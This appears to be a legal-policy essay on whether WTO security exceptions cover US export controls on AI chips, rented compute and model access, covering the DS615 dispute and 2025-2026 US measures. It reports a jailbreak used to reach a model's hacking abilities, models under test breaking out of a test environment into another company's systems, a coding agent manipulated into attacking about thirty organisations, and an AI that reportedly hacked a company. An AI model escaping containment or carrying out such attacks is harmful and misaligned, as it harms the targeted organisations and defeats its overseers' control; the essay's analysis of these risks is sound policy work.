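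The department tightened the rules for AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2023 and revised them again in March 2024, according to *WTO 安全例外条款解释与适用研究* (鄂晓梅 [E Xiaomei], 2024), a Chinese study of the WTO's security exceptions. According to Jaffe, the United States announced another round in December 2024, and China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Jaffe adds that in September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, then agreed to suspend that extension for a year if China eased its own controls on minerals. A complainant would probably cite this bargain as evidence that the restriction had little to do with security. The bargain proves little by itself, though, because governments also bargain over weapons.

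### China's complaint

China requested consultations on 12 December 2022, in the dispute numbered DS615. As Jaffe sets them out, it made these claims:

| Provision | What China claims the United States did |
|---|---|
| GATT Article I | Gave products bound for other members better treatment than like products bound for China |
| GATT Article XI | Restricted exports to China |
| GATT Article X:1, on publishing trade rules promptly | Told some chip companies to apply for the new licences before it had published the rule |
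| GATT Article X:3, on administering trade rules fairly | Did not apply its rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way |
| Article 2 of the agreement on trade-related investment measures | Used investment measures that conflict with GATT Article XI |
| Article 28 of the intellectual property treaty | Prevented patent owners from transferring and licensing their patents |
| GATS Article VI, on regulating services | Administered its limits on Americans' activities unreasonably, without a prompt and impartial review |

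The first two claims matter most. A discretionary licence aimed at one country very probably breaches both articles, so the outcome would depend on the security exception. China tried to answer that defence in advance by quoting the American export control statute, which is meant to preserve US "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors", and arguing that the US was stretching the exception to protect a commercial lead.

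China revised its request in February and September 2023, mostly to expand on the same grievances. In January 2025 it added two more specific points, that American officials now presumed they would approve licences for countries other than China, and that the rules required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China. The second point could weaken a defence based on military supply, because the location of a company's headquarters doesn't show whether it has military customers.

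The United States agreed to consultations but replied in January 2023 that national security issues are political and that the WTO cannot review or resolve them. When it let Taiwan join the consultations, it repeated that such issues are not open to review. It refused to let Russia join, citing the invasion of Ukraine and doubting that Russia had a substantial trade interest.

The American reply cited the security exceptions in three treaties without specifying a heading, which might not satisfy a panel. In the dispute over labels on Hong Kong goods, the United States also began by citing Article XXI as a whole, and only in its second submission said that its evidence fitted the emergency clause most naturally. The panel held that a government must identify the heading it relies on, but accepted that statement as enough. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use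 Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, expect the military-supply clause to matter more for chips because panels have interpreted "emergency" narrowly.

China could have requested a panel from February 2023 but had not done so when Jaffe wrote in 2026. One likely reason is that the United States could block any ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Another is that China might not want to win on every point. E Xiaomei calls the exception a double-edged sword, since a member that attacks it in one case may need it in the next. China restricts exports of some civilian drones on the ground that buyers could convert them to military use, and a strict reading of the clause would put that policy at risk. It would also affect other governments, since Japan, the Netherlands and Spain have introduced technology controls of their own. A 2023 WTO report found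 that members had justified 108 of their notified restrictions, or 15 percent, under Article XXI.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The clause covers traffic in "arms, ammunition and implements of war" and traffic in other goods when it is carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

The first half of the military-supply clause covers a chip only if it is an "implement of war". Ikeda's *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)* (2021) limits that phrase to things designed for war or mainly used in it, because the phrase appears beside arms and ammunition and a wider meaning would make the second half redundant. His reading includes a semiconductor built to military specifications but excludes a powerful commercial one. Svetlicinii and Su find no such distinction in the text, but they also expect most dual-use goods to fall under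 the second half.

The panel in the Russian case held that "relating to" requires a genuine connection between the government's measure and the trade in question. Ikeda also draws on Appellate Body rulings about Article XX(g), under which a measure must be "primarily aimed at" its objective and an incidental link is not enough. He thinks a panel should infer the aim from the measure's design and predictable effects rather than simply accept the government's assertions. The government would not have to prove that the measure had worked.

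"For the purpose of" is the hardest phrase for a broad chip control to satisfy. It concerns why people trade the goods, so it is not enough that an army could use them. American cotton may end up in army uniforms, but few people would call the cotton trade military supply. Ikeda concludes that someone in the trade must have at least some knowledge of where the goods are going. The French text, which he quotes, refers to articles *destinés* (intended) to supply the armed forces. That wording describes the goods rather than the trade, but it also requires a military destination.

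Harold Neff of the US War Department first proposed the words "directly or indirectly" in 1947, during the American delegation's internal talks. Svetlicinii and Su report that he wanted the treaty to match US law, which let the government control goods used directly or indirectly to supply a foreign military establishment, as well as "any article" affecting US security in times of international crisis. His colleagues voted the phrase down because they expected other countries to abuse it.

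The phrase came back that August because of Australia's concern about iron ore. Australia had banned iron ore exports to Japan in 1938, believing Japan would use the ore for military purposes. But the ore would have gone to ordinary smelters first, and the Australian delegate doubted that a smelter was a military establishment. Australia therefore asked for an exception covering whatever a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The United States, Canada and Norway thought this far too wide. The Americans offered "directly or indirectly" instead, and Australia dropped its proposal. The American delegate explained that the clause already applied if the exporting country was "satisfied" that the sale was meant to supply a military establishment, immediately or ultimately.

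Both sides in the chip dispute can use that explanation. Kim reads the drafting history as favouring deference to the exporting government, and the word "satisfied" does support that reading. But the delegate was talking about the purpose of a transaction, and governments had just rejected an exception for long-term security plans. A policy of keeping a rival several years behind in computing looks a lot like such a plan. The American law that Neff had in mind also allowed control over any article only in a crisis, and that power roughly corresponds to the emergency clause, not this one.

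Australia's example does help a government that wants to act early, because the embargo began four years before Japan attacked Australia. Belgium suggested that the emergency clause would cover such a case, but the other delegations went ahead with the change to the military-supply clause. They apparently accepted that a state could cut off military supplies well before a war, though the danger they had in mind was still a foreign army.

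The last phrase, "a military establishment", probably covers the wider defence apparatus as well as fighting units. Svetlicinii and Su infer this from the National Military Establishment, which the US Congress created while governments were negotiating the text and which became the Department of Defense in 1949. It included the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a Munitions Board and a Research and Development Board. On this reading, a military research laboratory would count but a private cloud company would not. A government blocking sales to such a company would have to show that the company was supplying the military indirectly.

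### A commercial AI chip for a civilian cloud company

Suppose an American firm wants to sell several thousand commercial AI chips to a Chinese cloud company that rents computing time to online shops, hospitals and universities. American officials refuse the export licence, although they have no evidence that the company has a military customer.

The case for the refusal starts from the Chinese military's demand for the chips. Jaffe cites a Reuters report that the military had obtained commercial Nvidia chips despite the controls, and he thinks even a ban on ordinary chips would therefore probably satisfy the clause. He also points to the Hong Kong panel's remark that the headings on nuclear materials and military supply concern areas of action, not the gravity of a situation. The United States would therefore not have to show that its relations with China were close to breakdown.

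China's policy of military-civil fusion strengthens this argument. It encourages private companies to supply the People's Liberation Army and share research facilities with it. A civilian buyer could become a military supplier within a year, and a foreign government might not find out. But if the policy alone were enough to justify controls, every company in China would count as a channel to the army, and the United States could block almost any export there. Czechoslovakia made the same objection in 1949, complaining that "war potential" covered practically everything.

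Ikeda proposes three factors for judging controls under the second half of the clause. The first is the likelihood that the goods will reach a military establishment. In his first semiconductor example, the exporting state may refuse a sale to a wholesaler that often deals with a military factory. In his second, an official refuses a sale to a local Netflix data centre because he hates Netflix, and the refusal is very unlikely to relate to military supply. The cloud company is closer to Netflix, although it could rent its chips to an army laboratory, which Netflix would not normally do.

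His second factor is the product's military sensitivity and range of uses. These can change over time. In 1939 the Japanese government planned to give the army and navy 1.43 million tons of steel, more than the 1.27 million it set aside for general civilian demand. In 2010 defence took only about 3 percent of American steel. Chips have moved in the same direction. Kim notes that the US government was their only buyer until 1962. An AI chip's wide civilian use counts against the refusal, but its usefulness for designing weapons supports it.

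The third factor is military tension involving the state that imposes the control. The United States could show some tension with China, and this clause presumably requires less tension than the emergency clause, since otherwise it would add very little. So Ikeda's factors don't all favor the United States. The sale is unlikely to supply the army, and this is the main weakness in the American case because that factor is the most closely tied to the clause's wording.

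Svetlicinii and Su apply a two-stage test, which they call a purpose test. A government may put a product on its control list if it has evidence of a possible military use. To refuse a licence, it must have information at the time of the decision that the shipment is probably meant for a military establishment. On this test, the United States may require a licence for AI chips but should not refuse the cloud company without some grounds for suspicion. A general presumption of refusal makes the second stage nearly meaningless, because officials can reject an application without finding out anything about the buyer.

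By contrast, the United States accused the 42 Chinese companies it added to the Entity List in October 2023 of supplying American chips to Russia's defence sector. If the accusation was true, the military-supply clause covered the restrictions, even though the companies were civilian.

The purpose test may do little to prevent abuse, as its proponents acknowledge, because Article XXI(a) lets a government withhold information for security reasons. A panel that cannot see the intelligence may have to accept public evidence that an army could use the product. *Dual-Use Items and the WTO* (2026) proposes standards of proof for such cases, but no panel has adopted one.

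A military purpose is harder to prove for chips than for many other goods. In 1949 the United States told GATT members about an application to export ball bearings, supposedly for farm machinery. American experts concluded from the bearings' size, type and precision that they were for aircraft or other military uses. Officials can learn much less from an AI chip's specifications, since the same chip can recommend products to shoppers or simulate a missile, so they have to learn about the customers. That is difficult when the buyer rents out computing time.

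E Xiaomei argues that the American controls fail the clause because they ignore end use. Before 2022, she writes, an exporter could get a licence by showing that the use was not military, but the newer rules cover civilian products and usually lead to refusal. She accepts that security is one American motive but considers the technological lead the main one. She thinks the panel should require the United States to prove that the products it restricts are closely tied to war and have a clear military use. She also cites *Not Trading With the Enemy* by Hrynkiv and Lavrijssen (2024) for the point that a complete ban is harder to justify than case-by-case approval.

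Her argument about end use is strong, but her standard for the product is probably too strict, because the second half of the clause covers even ordinary goods, such as boots, if somebody is supplying them to an army. She also presents "directly or indirectly" as a safeguard against abuse. That phrase was narrower than Australia's proposal but wider than the draft it amended, and the drafters added it to cover goods passing through civilian hands.

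Applied to the cloud company, the different readings would probably give these results:

| Reading | No known military customer | Good evidence of military customers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refusal allowed, and no panel may check | The same |
| Jaffe | Refusal probably allowed | Refusal allowed |
| Ikeda | Refusal doubtful | Refusal probably allowed |
| Svetlicinii and Su | Licence requirement allowed, refusal not | Refusal allowed |
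| E Xiaomei | Refusal not allowed | Refusal allowed for military end use |

Svetlicinii and Su's reading fits the text and the drafting history best. It lets a government require licences for a whole class of chips and act on a reasonable suspicion, while still giving some effect to the word "purpose". The United States would have a good defence for refusing sales to the army's suppliers, and a much weaker one for refusing every large civilian buyer. Its defence would improve if officials examined each buyer and approved those without military links.

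A panel might still be more lenient than this. The Saudi panel rejected a measure only when it could see no plausible link to security, and chips are obviously linked to weapons. But that test applied only to whether a measure protects a security interest. The measure must also fall within one of the headings, and panels judge that objectively.

A further problem arises if the cloud company does serve the army, because the rented chips stay in the company's data centre and the army receives only the results of calculations. In Australia's example, the iron ore would have become steel and then weapons, so the goods themselves would have reached the military in some form. "Indirectly" is probably broad enough to cover the chips, since their sale helps to supply the army, but the 1947 drafters were thinking of materials that pass from one factory to the next.

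### Japan's chemicals and Korea's complaint

The nearest parallel to the chip dispute is Japan's 2019 decision to tighten its controls on three products that South Korean companies need to make chips. Japan stopped allowing bulk licences for exports of these products and the related technology to Korea, but still allowed them for other countries. Korea complained to the WTO that September. Ikeda reports that Korea accused Japan of using export controls for diplomatic aims unrelated to security.

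Japan never answered Korea's complaint in writing at the WTO. Its trade minister told a press conference in June 2020 that the controls were "WTO-consistent" and did not disrupt supply chains. Some lawyers thought Japan could rely on Article XXI(c), which covers duties under the United Nations Charter, because Security Council Resolution 1540 requires certain export controls. The two governments did not argue over whether the security exception covers dual-use goods, and Korea withdrew the case in March 2023.

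Like the chips for the cloud company, the Japanese chemicals went to civilian buyers. Japan's controls were milder, because exporters could still apply for individual licences without facing a presumption of refusal. But Japan had no military confrontation with Korea comparable to the one between the United States and China, so Ikeda's third factor would have helped it less. To satisfy the purpose test, Japan would have needed information that particular shipments were going to armed forces.

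Jaffe cites a study which found that the controls sharply reduced shipments of the affected chemicals from Japan to Korea, while both countries traded more with the United States. Korean exports of chipmaking equipment to China also rose, which the researchers took as a sign that Korean firms had moved some production to where the chemicals were easier to get. Such a shift would weaken a defence under Article XX, which requires a government to show that its measure contributes to its aim. It would matter less under the military-supply clause, because on Ikeda's reading a control that buyers avoid can still be lawful if the government designed it to keep goods from an army.

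## 2025 and 2026: controls reach cloud access and AI models

The chip controls of 2022 left a large gap because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them in foreign data centres. The US government did not treat remote access as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls on dual-use goods, had taken that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

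Between January 2025 and November 2026 the government adopted three measures that covered more than chip shipments to China. They extended to AI models and rented compute, which makes the WTO's rules on services relevant as well as those on goods.

### A worldwide licence that nobody had to obtain

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a few days before it left office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also put model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under export control for the first time, but only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers keep the weights private. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), eighteen close allies would have had preferential access to chips, countries under a US arms embargo would have had almost no access, and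 all other countries would have faced a cap on the compute they could import.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) opens with the official reasons for the controls. Citing US intelligence agencies, the bureau warned that AI could support advanced military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, power cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that provides an amateur with protocols and troubleshooting advice. The bureau was worried about non-state groups as well as governments.

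The bureau also quoted the export control statute's passage on keeping American technological leadership, which China had used against the United States in its WTO complaint. But the bureau cited leadership as a reason to give companies until May 2025 to comply, not as a reason for the restriction itself.

This was probably the closest any government has come to a worldwide compute limit. A buyer's treatment depended largely on its country, whereas version B of the running example sets the same conditions for every buyer. Allies would have had an advantage over other WTO members, which Article I forbids unless an exception applies. The United States alone chose the favoured countries, with no international agreement for others to join, as there is in version C.

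In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). It did not quickly settle on a replacement. Korea Economic Institute's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* reports that the Commerce Department circulated a draft in early March 2026 requiring licences for virtually all AI chip exports, then withdrew it on 13 March. The Diffusion Rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026.

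### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone.

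Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the bureau to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

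The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Press reports said that an American company had warned officials that users could reach the model's hacking abilities this way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the same explanation but disputes how serious the problem was. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that no other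 agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

A second letter, on 26 June, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had assessed "diversion risks" and Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored international access to Fable the next day with tighter guardrails.

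That outcome suggests the government was mainly worried about misuse, since better safeguards would do little if the model's existence were itself the danger. The scope of the order is harder to explain. If the concern was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, the order did not need to cover Canadians. If the concern was that anyone could get past the safeguards, that included Americans, yet the order left them free to use the models.

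### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

The third measure took effect on 19 November 2026, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. The official announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

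"Super Intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. A footnote in the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), explains that an executive order requires officials to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence". An "SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the phrase is not evidence that the government was worried about superintelligent systems.

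The rule has two main controls. The first requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Officials decide applications case by case.

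The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre in Japan bought chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, someone in Japan needs an American licence for the change. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain one. The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which determine what online shops and social networks show their users, because the bureau considers them less of a security threat.

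The second control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The bureau chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up somewhere else. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

If the government defended the rule as a safety measure, the exemption for recommender systems would be easier to justify than the one for American companies. A recommender system is less likely to cause a catastrophe than a frontier model, so that exemption is at least related to the danger. The exemption for American companies makes sense if the aim is to stop diversion, because the US government can punish an American parent more easily, but not if the aim is to prevent accidents or loss of control,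 which American companies could cause too.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Wiley's alert both give the threshold for a "significant" volume as 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

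The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so about 760 of these chips would reach the threshold of 12,000,000. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

By comparison, Barnett estimates that a frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, which is fairly typical for training, 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds extra duties. They would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control model weights. The November threshold is therefore well below what frontier training needs, but the bureau also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models,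 which takes far fewer chips than training them.

A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several places. The rule partly deals with this by counting chips across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as one facility. But TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how much work a customer does with them. The Korea Economic Institute paper proposes a "compute quota" instead, which would count the compute each customer uses over time. It points out that a hundred chips running for six months give a developer far more capability than the same chips running for two days. Such a quota would suit a safety limit better, although someone would have to meter each customer's use.

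### The reasons, sorted

The government's stated reasons fall into these groups:

| Measure | Rival militaries | Misuse | Commercial or technological lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced military and intelligence uses | Weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, cyberattacks, mass surveillance | US leadership, cited as a reason to delay compliance |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign military intelligence, through the legal power cited | None in the letter, though press reports and Anthropic point to a jailbreak | None |
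| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Better weapons, support for foreign armed forces and spies | Cyberattacks, "weaponized disinformation" | Theft of algorithms |

The groups overlap, since a biological weapon is a military danger if an army builds it and misuse if a terrorist does. The Diffusion Rule's explanation covered both, while the November rule targets companies from particular countries. Theft of algorithms is also hard to classify, because it could threaten a company's profits or a country's security.

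The bureau did not list loss of human control among the dangers when it introduced the two rules, and Lutnick's letter gave no explanation. The idea was known in Washington by November. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test broke out of what it believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models went rogue, and blame the people who had reduced their safeguards and failed to contain them. But a government that wanted to justify a compute limit by loss of control could at least have pointed to a recent incident.

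All three measures therefore give some support to a limit justified by the risk of misuse, which the United States has now officially given as a reason for controlling compute. They are much weaker precedents for a limit justified by the risk of losing control of AI.

### Reactions from China, Singapore and France

China objected to the November rule at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who also accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction" and of stretching the concept of national security. He said China would take necessary steps to protect its interests, but he did not mention the WTO in the reported remarks.

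On the day the government released the rule, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports him saying that the two countries had "a very good relationship". A complainant would quote that against any claim of an emergency in international relations.

Singapore was more accommodating. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that officials were asking Washington how the licences would work and that she wanted to "facilitate trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*. She also said Singapore does not accept companies that break other countries' laws. Singapore has a good claim under GATT Articles I and XI, because exporters now need a discretionary licence to ship chips there but not to many other WTO members.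 However, it hosts about 6,000 American firms, and the bureau has threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, so Singapore probably has more to gain from licence approvals than from a WTO ruling.

The June directive had upset allies too. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. France would have a much weaker legal claim than Singapore, because its users lost a service.

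### What kind of service is rented compute?

WTO members usually list their GATS commitments by sector, using a 1991 classification that refers to a United Nations product list. The classification isn't compulsory, and it has no entry for cloud computing. A paper from the UN Statistics Division records several views on how to classify cloud computing. Some thought it was a mixture of data processing, telecommunications and other services, while others thought it was a new service. Still others thought that division 84 of the UN list, on computer and related services, already covered most supposedly new computer services.

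A WTO member that made commitments on computer services in the 1990s has already opened its market to foreign cloud companies if renting compute counts as a computer service. If it counts as a new service, the member has made no specific commitment on it. Smith (2017), in *Technological Neutrality*, quotes India's preliminary view, from a 2001 discussion of financial services, that existing commitments would not apply to new services delivered through new technologies. WTO panels have been less sympathetic to this view. In *US – Gambling*, the panel held that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including the internet.

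China has taken the broad view when it helped Chinese companies. When the United States tried to bar downloads of TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China argued that American commitments on computer services, telecommunications and several other sectors covered both apps, according to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*. Under the broad view, rented compute is very probably covered too. This view seems better, because storing and processing data for a customer was a computer service long before people called it the cloud.

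Access to an AI model over the internet fits the same category. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model itself. For this reason, the Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the June directive concerned an export under US law. The department might reply that a rival can train a copy of the model on enough of its answers, a technique known as distillation. Either way, the US classification would not bind a WTO panel. Model access is not a product, even if US law calls it an "export", so GATT Article XI would not apply.

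### Does the GATS protect a foreign customer?

Suppose the United States forbids its cloud companies to rent compute to hospitals in Malaysia but lets them serve hospitals in Japan. Restricting chip shipments this way would breach GATT Article I. But the GATS rules on most-favoured-nation treatment, market access and equal treatment protect only other members' services and suppliers. They would not protect the Malaysian hospital, which is only a customer buying an American service from an American supplier.

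The GATS applies to all measures "affecting trade in services", and a sale from the United States to Malaysia is trade in services. The restriction therefore falls within the treaty's scope, but a complainant would still need to identify an article that forbids it.

Article VI is the best candidate. In sectors where a member has made commitments, it must administer measures of general application affecting services in a reasonable, objective and impartial way, and the text does not confine this duty to foreign suppliers. China relied on Article VI in its 2022 complaint and might do so again if American officials handled cloud licences arbitrarily. But Article VI mostly concerns how officials apply a restriction, and they could apply a strict one fairly. It would also help little against the June directive, because a letter to one company is hardly a measure of general application.

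The GATS places almost no limit on a state's power to restrict its own companies' exports of services. The United States could cut off French users of an American model without having to prove at the WTO that their access posed any danger.

The position changes when a restriction affects foreign suppliers, as a cap on rented compute could if it also applied to foreign cloud companies operating in the exporting state. If that state has made a commitment on computer services, Article XVI forbids it to set quotas on their output. In *US – Gambling* the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on a service as a quota of zero, so a cloud company might argue that a ban on renting out very large clusters is one too. However, a footnote to Article XVI allows limits on the inputs to a service. Compute is an input for a company that sells access to AI models but the output of a company that rents out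 chips, so the same cap might be lawful for the first and a breach for the second, unless an exception applied.

The November rule affects foreign suppliers abroad. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for its chips, while a Japanese competitor can still buy them without one unless it serves the restricted customers. Malaysia could argue that the United States is treating its service suppliers worse than Japan's. In a 1997 dispute over bananas, the Appellate Body accepted that the same measure can come under both the GATT and the GATS, which would help Malaysia's case. The United States would answer that the Malaysian company is not selling anything to or from American territory. The GATS definition of trade in services doesn't require such a sale, but Malaysia's argument is untested, and its claims about the chips themselves are simpler.

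The exemption for American companies would be harder to challenge under the GATS. The most-favoured-nation rule requires the United States to treat Malaysian suppliers as well as those of other foreign countries, but not as well as American ones. A separate duty to treat foreign suppliers as well as domestic ones applies only where the United States has made commitments, and these concern access to the American market rather than to customers in Asia.

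The location of the data centres therefore matters for an AI-safety limit. A government could stop its own cloud companies from renting large amounts of compute to foreigners and face few objections under the GATS. To control a data centre abroad, it would need leverage over the owner, which in the November rule comes from the supply of chips. Using that leverage would again mean restricting exports of goods, and the government would need an exception under the GATT.

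## Would a danger from AI itself satisfy the security exception?

A state that limits chip exports because AI is dangerous may prefer Article XXI to Article XX(b), since under Article XXI it would not have to prove that the limit is necessary or treats countries alike.

A government citing a danger from AI itself would still have to show that its measure falls under one of the exception's headings, name an essential security interest, and plausibly connect the measure to that interest. Two headings could apply to chips. The military-supply clause applies only if there is a military buyer somewhere along the supply chain, and the emergency clause applies only if relations between states have broken down or nearly so.

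### The interest is the easy part

The panel in the Russian case defined essential security interests to include protecting the population from external threats. It added that these interests "can be expected to vary with changing circumstances", in the extracts that Weiler and colleagues reprint. The definition does not require the threat to come from an army, or even from someone who means harm.

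Jaffe points out that no panel has rejected a security interest put forward by a government, but only the Russian and Saudi panels got far enough to examine one. Still, an engineered disease, an attack on a power grid and an AI system that escapes its developers could all harm a population and come from abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state which loses control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states". If that is right, other states can call that loss of control an external threat.

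The government would have to describe the danger more specifically than Russia did, because an AI danger is further from armed conflict. A reference to "risks from AI" would probably be too vague. A statement that large training runs in uninspected data centres could produce systems able to disable hospitals and power stations would probably be enough.

### A rival army's use of AI

When the danger is a rival's army, the security interest matches the heading of the exception that a government would invoke. American officials say the main reason for their chip controls is to slow China's military modernisation. That is an ordinary defence interest, and withholding chips is plausibly connected with it.

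Jaffe thinks the United States should rely mainly on the military-supply clause rather than claim an emergency. He notes that the steel panel found that general concerns about military supply did not amount to an emergency, even when combined with a wish to secure metal for critical infrastructure. The scope of the military-supply clause depends on who the buyers are, as the dispute over American chip controls shows.

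The Article XXI clause concerns who receives the goods, whatever the exporting state's reason for restricting them. If a government refuses to sell to a rival's army because it fears the army will put an unreliable AI system in charge of its weapons and lose control of it, the refusal would fall under the clause. The feared harm is an accident, but the buyer is a military establishment. The clause doesn't cover a refusal to sell to a civilian company that trains an equally unreliable system.

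### Attacks by private groups

A government could instead limit compute to keep terrorists or criminals from using AI for biological or cyber attacks. This is a strong security interest, since the Saudi panel accepted protection from terrorism as one in a single sentence. But no reading so far treats a terrorist cell as a "military establishment", so the military-supply clause would not cover a refusal to sell to terrorists.

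The emergency clause does not fit much better. Terrorism and crime constantly cross borders without bringing relations between governments close to a breakdown. In the Saudi case, there was an emergency because several states had cut ties with Qatar. When a private group acts without a government behind it, there is no government to cut ties with.

Recent experience suggests that even an AI attack involving a government may not produce an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A year later, the American president described relations with China as very good. If relations can be that good after an AI-run attack by a rival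 state's hackers, an attack by a private gang is unlikely to produce an emergency unless it is vastly more destructive.

A complainant could also challenge the connection between a compute limit and cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A gang could run such a model on a modest number of chips, so a limit on large clusters would not stop it. The exporting state could answer that the limit slows the training of the next, more dangerous model. That answer would probably suffice, since a measure fails only if the link is implausible.

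If the danger is biological weapons, a government could try to invoke Article XXI(c), which covers obligations under the United Nations Charter. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires export controls to keep such weapons from private groups, and its definition of related materials includes equipment on national control lists that someone could use to design them. A government could argue that a computing cluster able to train a model for designing pathogens fits that definition.

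The argument is reasonable for a licence that screens buyers and checks what they train. It is weaker for a flat cap on every large training run, since most runs have nothing to do with biology and the resolution does not require anyone to stop them. It does not support limits meant to prevent cyberattacks.

### Losing control of an AI system

Suppose a civilian laboratory loses control of an AI system it trained, and the system spreads to computers in other countries. Those countries have an obvious security interest in preventing this, but the danger fits neither heading of the security exception well, because no army bought the chips and no state attacked another.

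The panel in the dispute over labels on Hong Kong goods gave weight to the word "in". It wrote in its report, published by the WTO, that "not any emergency would qualify", but only one that occurs in international relations and directly concerns them. A disaster that crosses a border does not obviously qualify. The panel added that it would assess how far relations had deteriorated without reviewing "the merits or the veracity" of the cause.

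Under Article XX, the exporting state must persuade a panel that the danger from AI is real. Under the emergency clause it need not, so the scientific dispute about whether AI could escape human control hardly matters to the case. But a state could prove beyond doubt that a training run abroad threatened millions of people and still lose under that clause, because it was on good terms with the country where the run was taking place.

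Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the gap. The first was at Hugging Face in July, and in August the BBC reported that Meta had also said its AI had hacked a company. Governments can cite both as evidence that containment fails in practice, but neither was a dispute between states.

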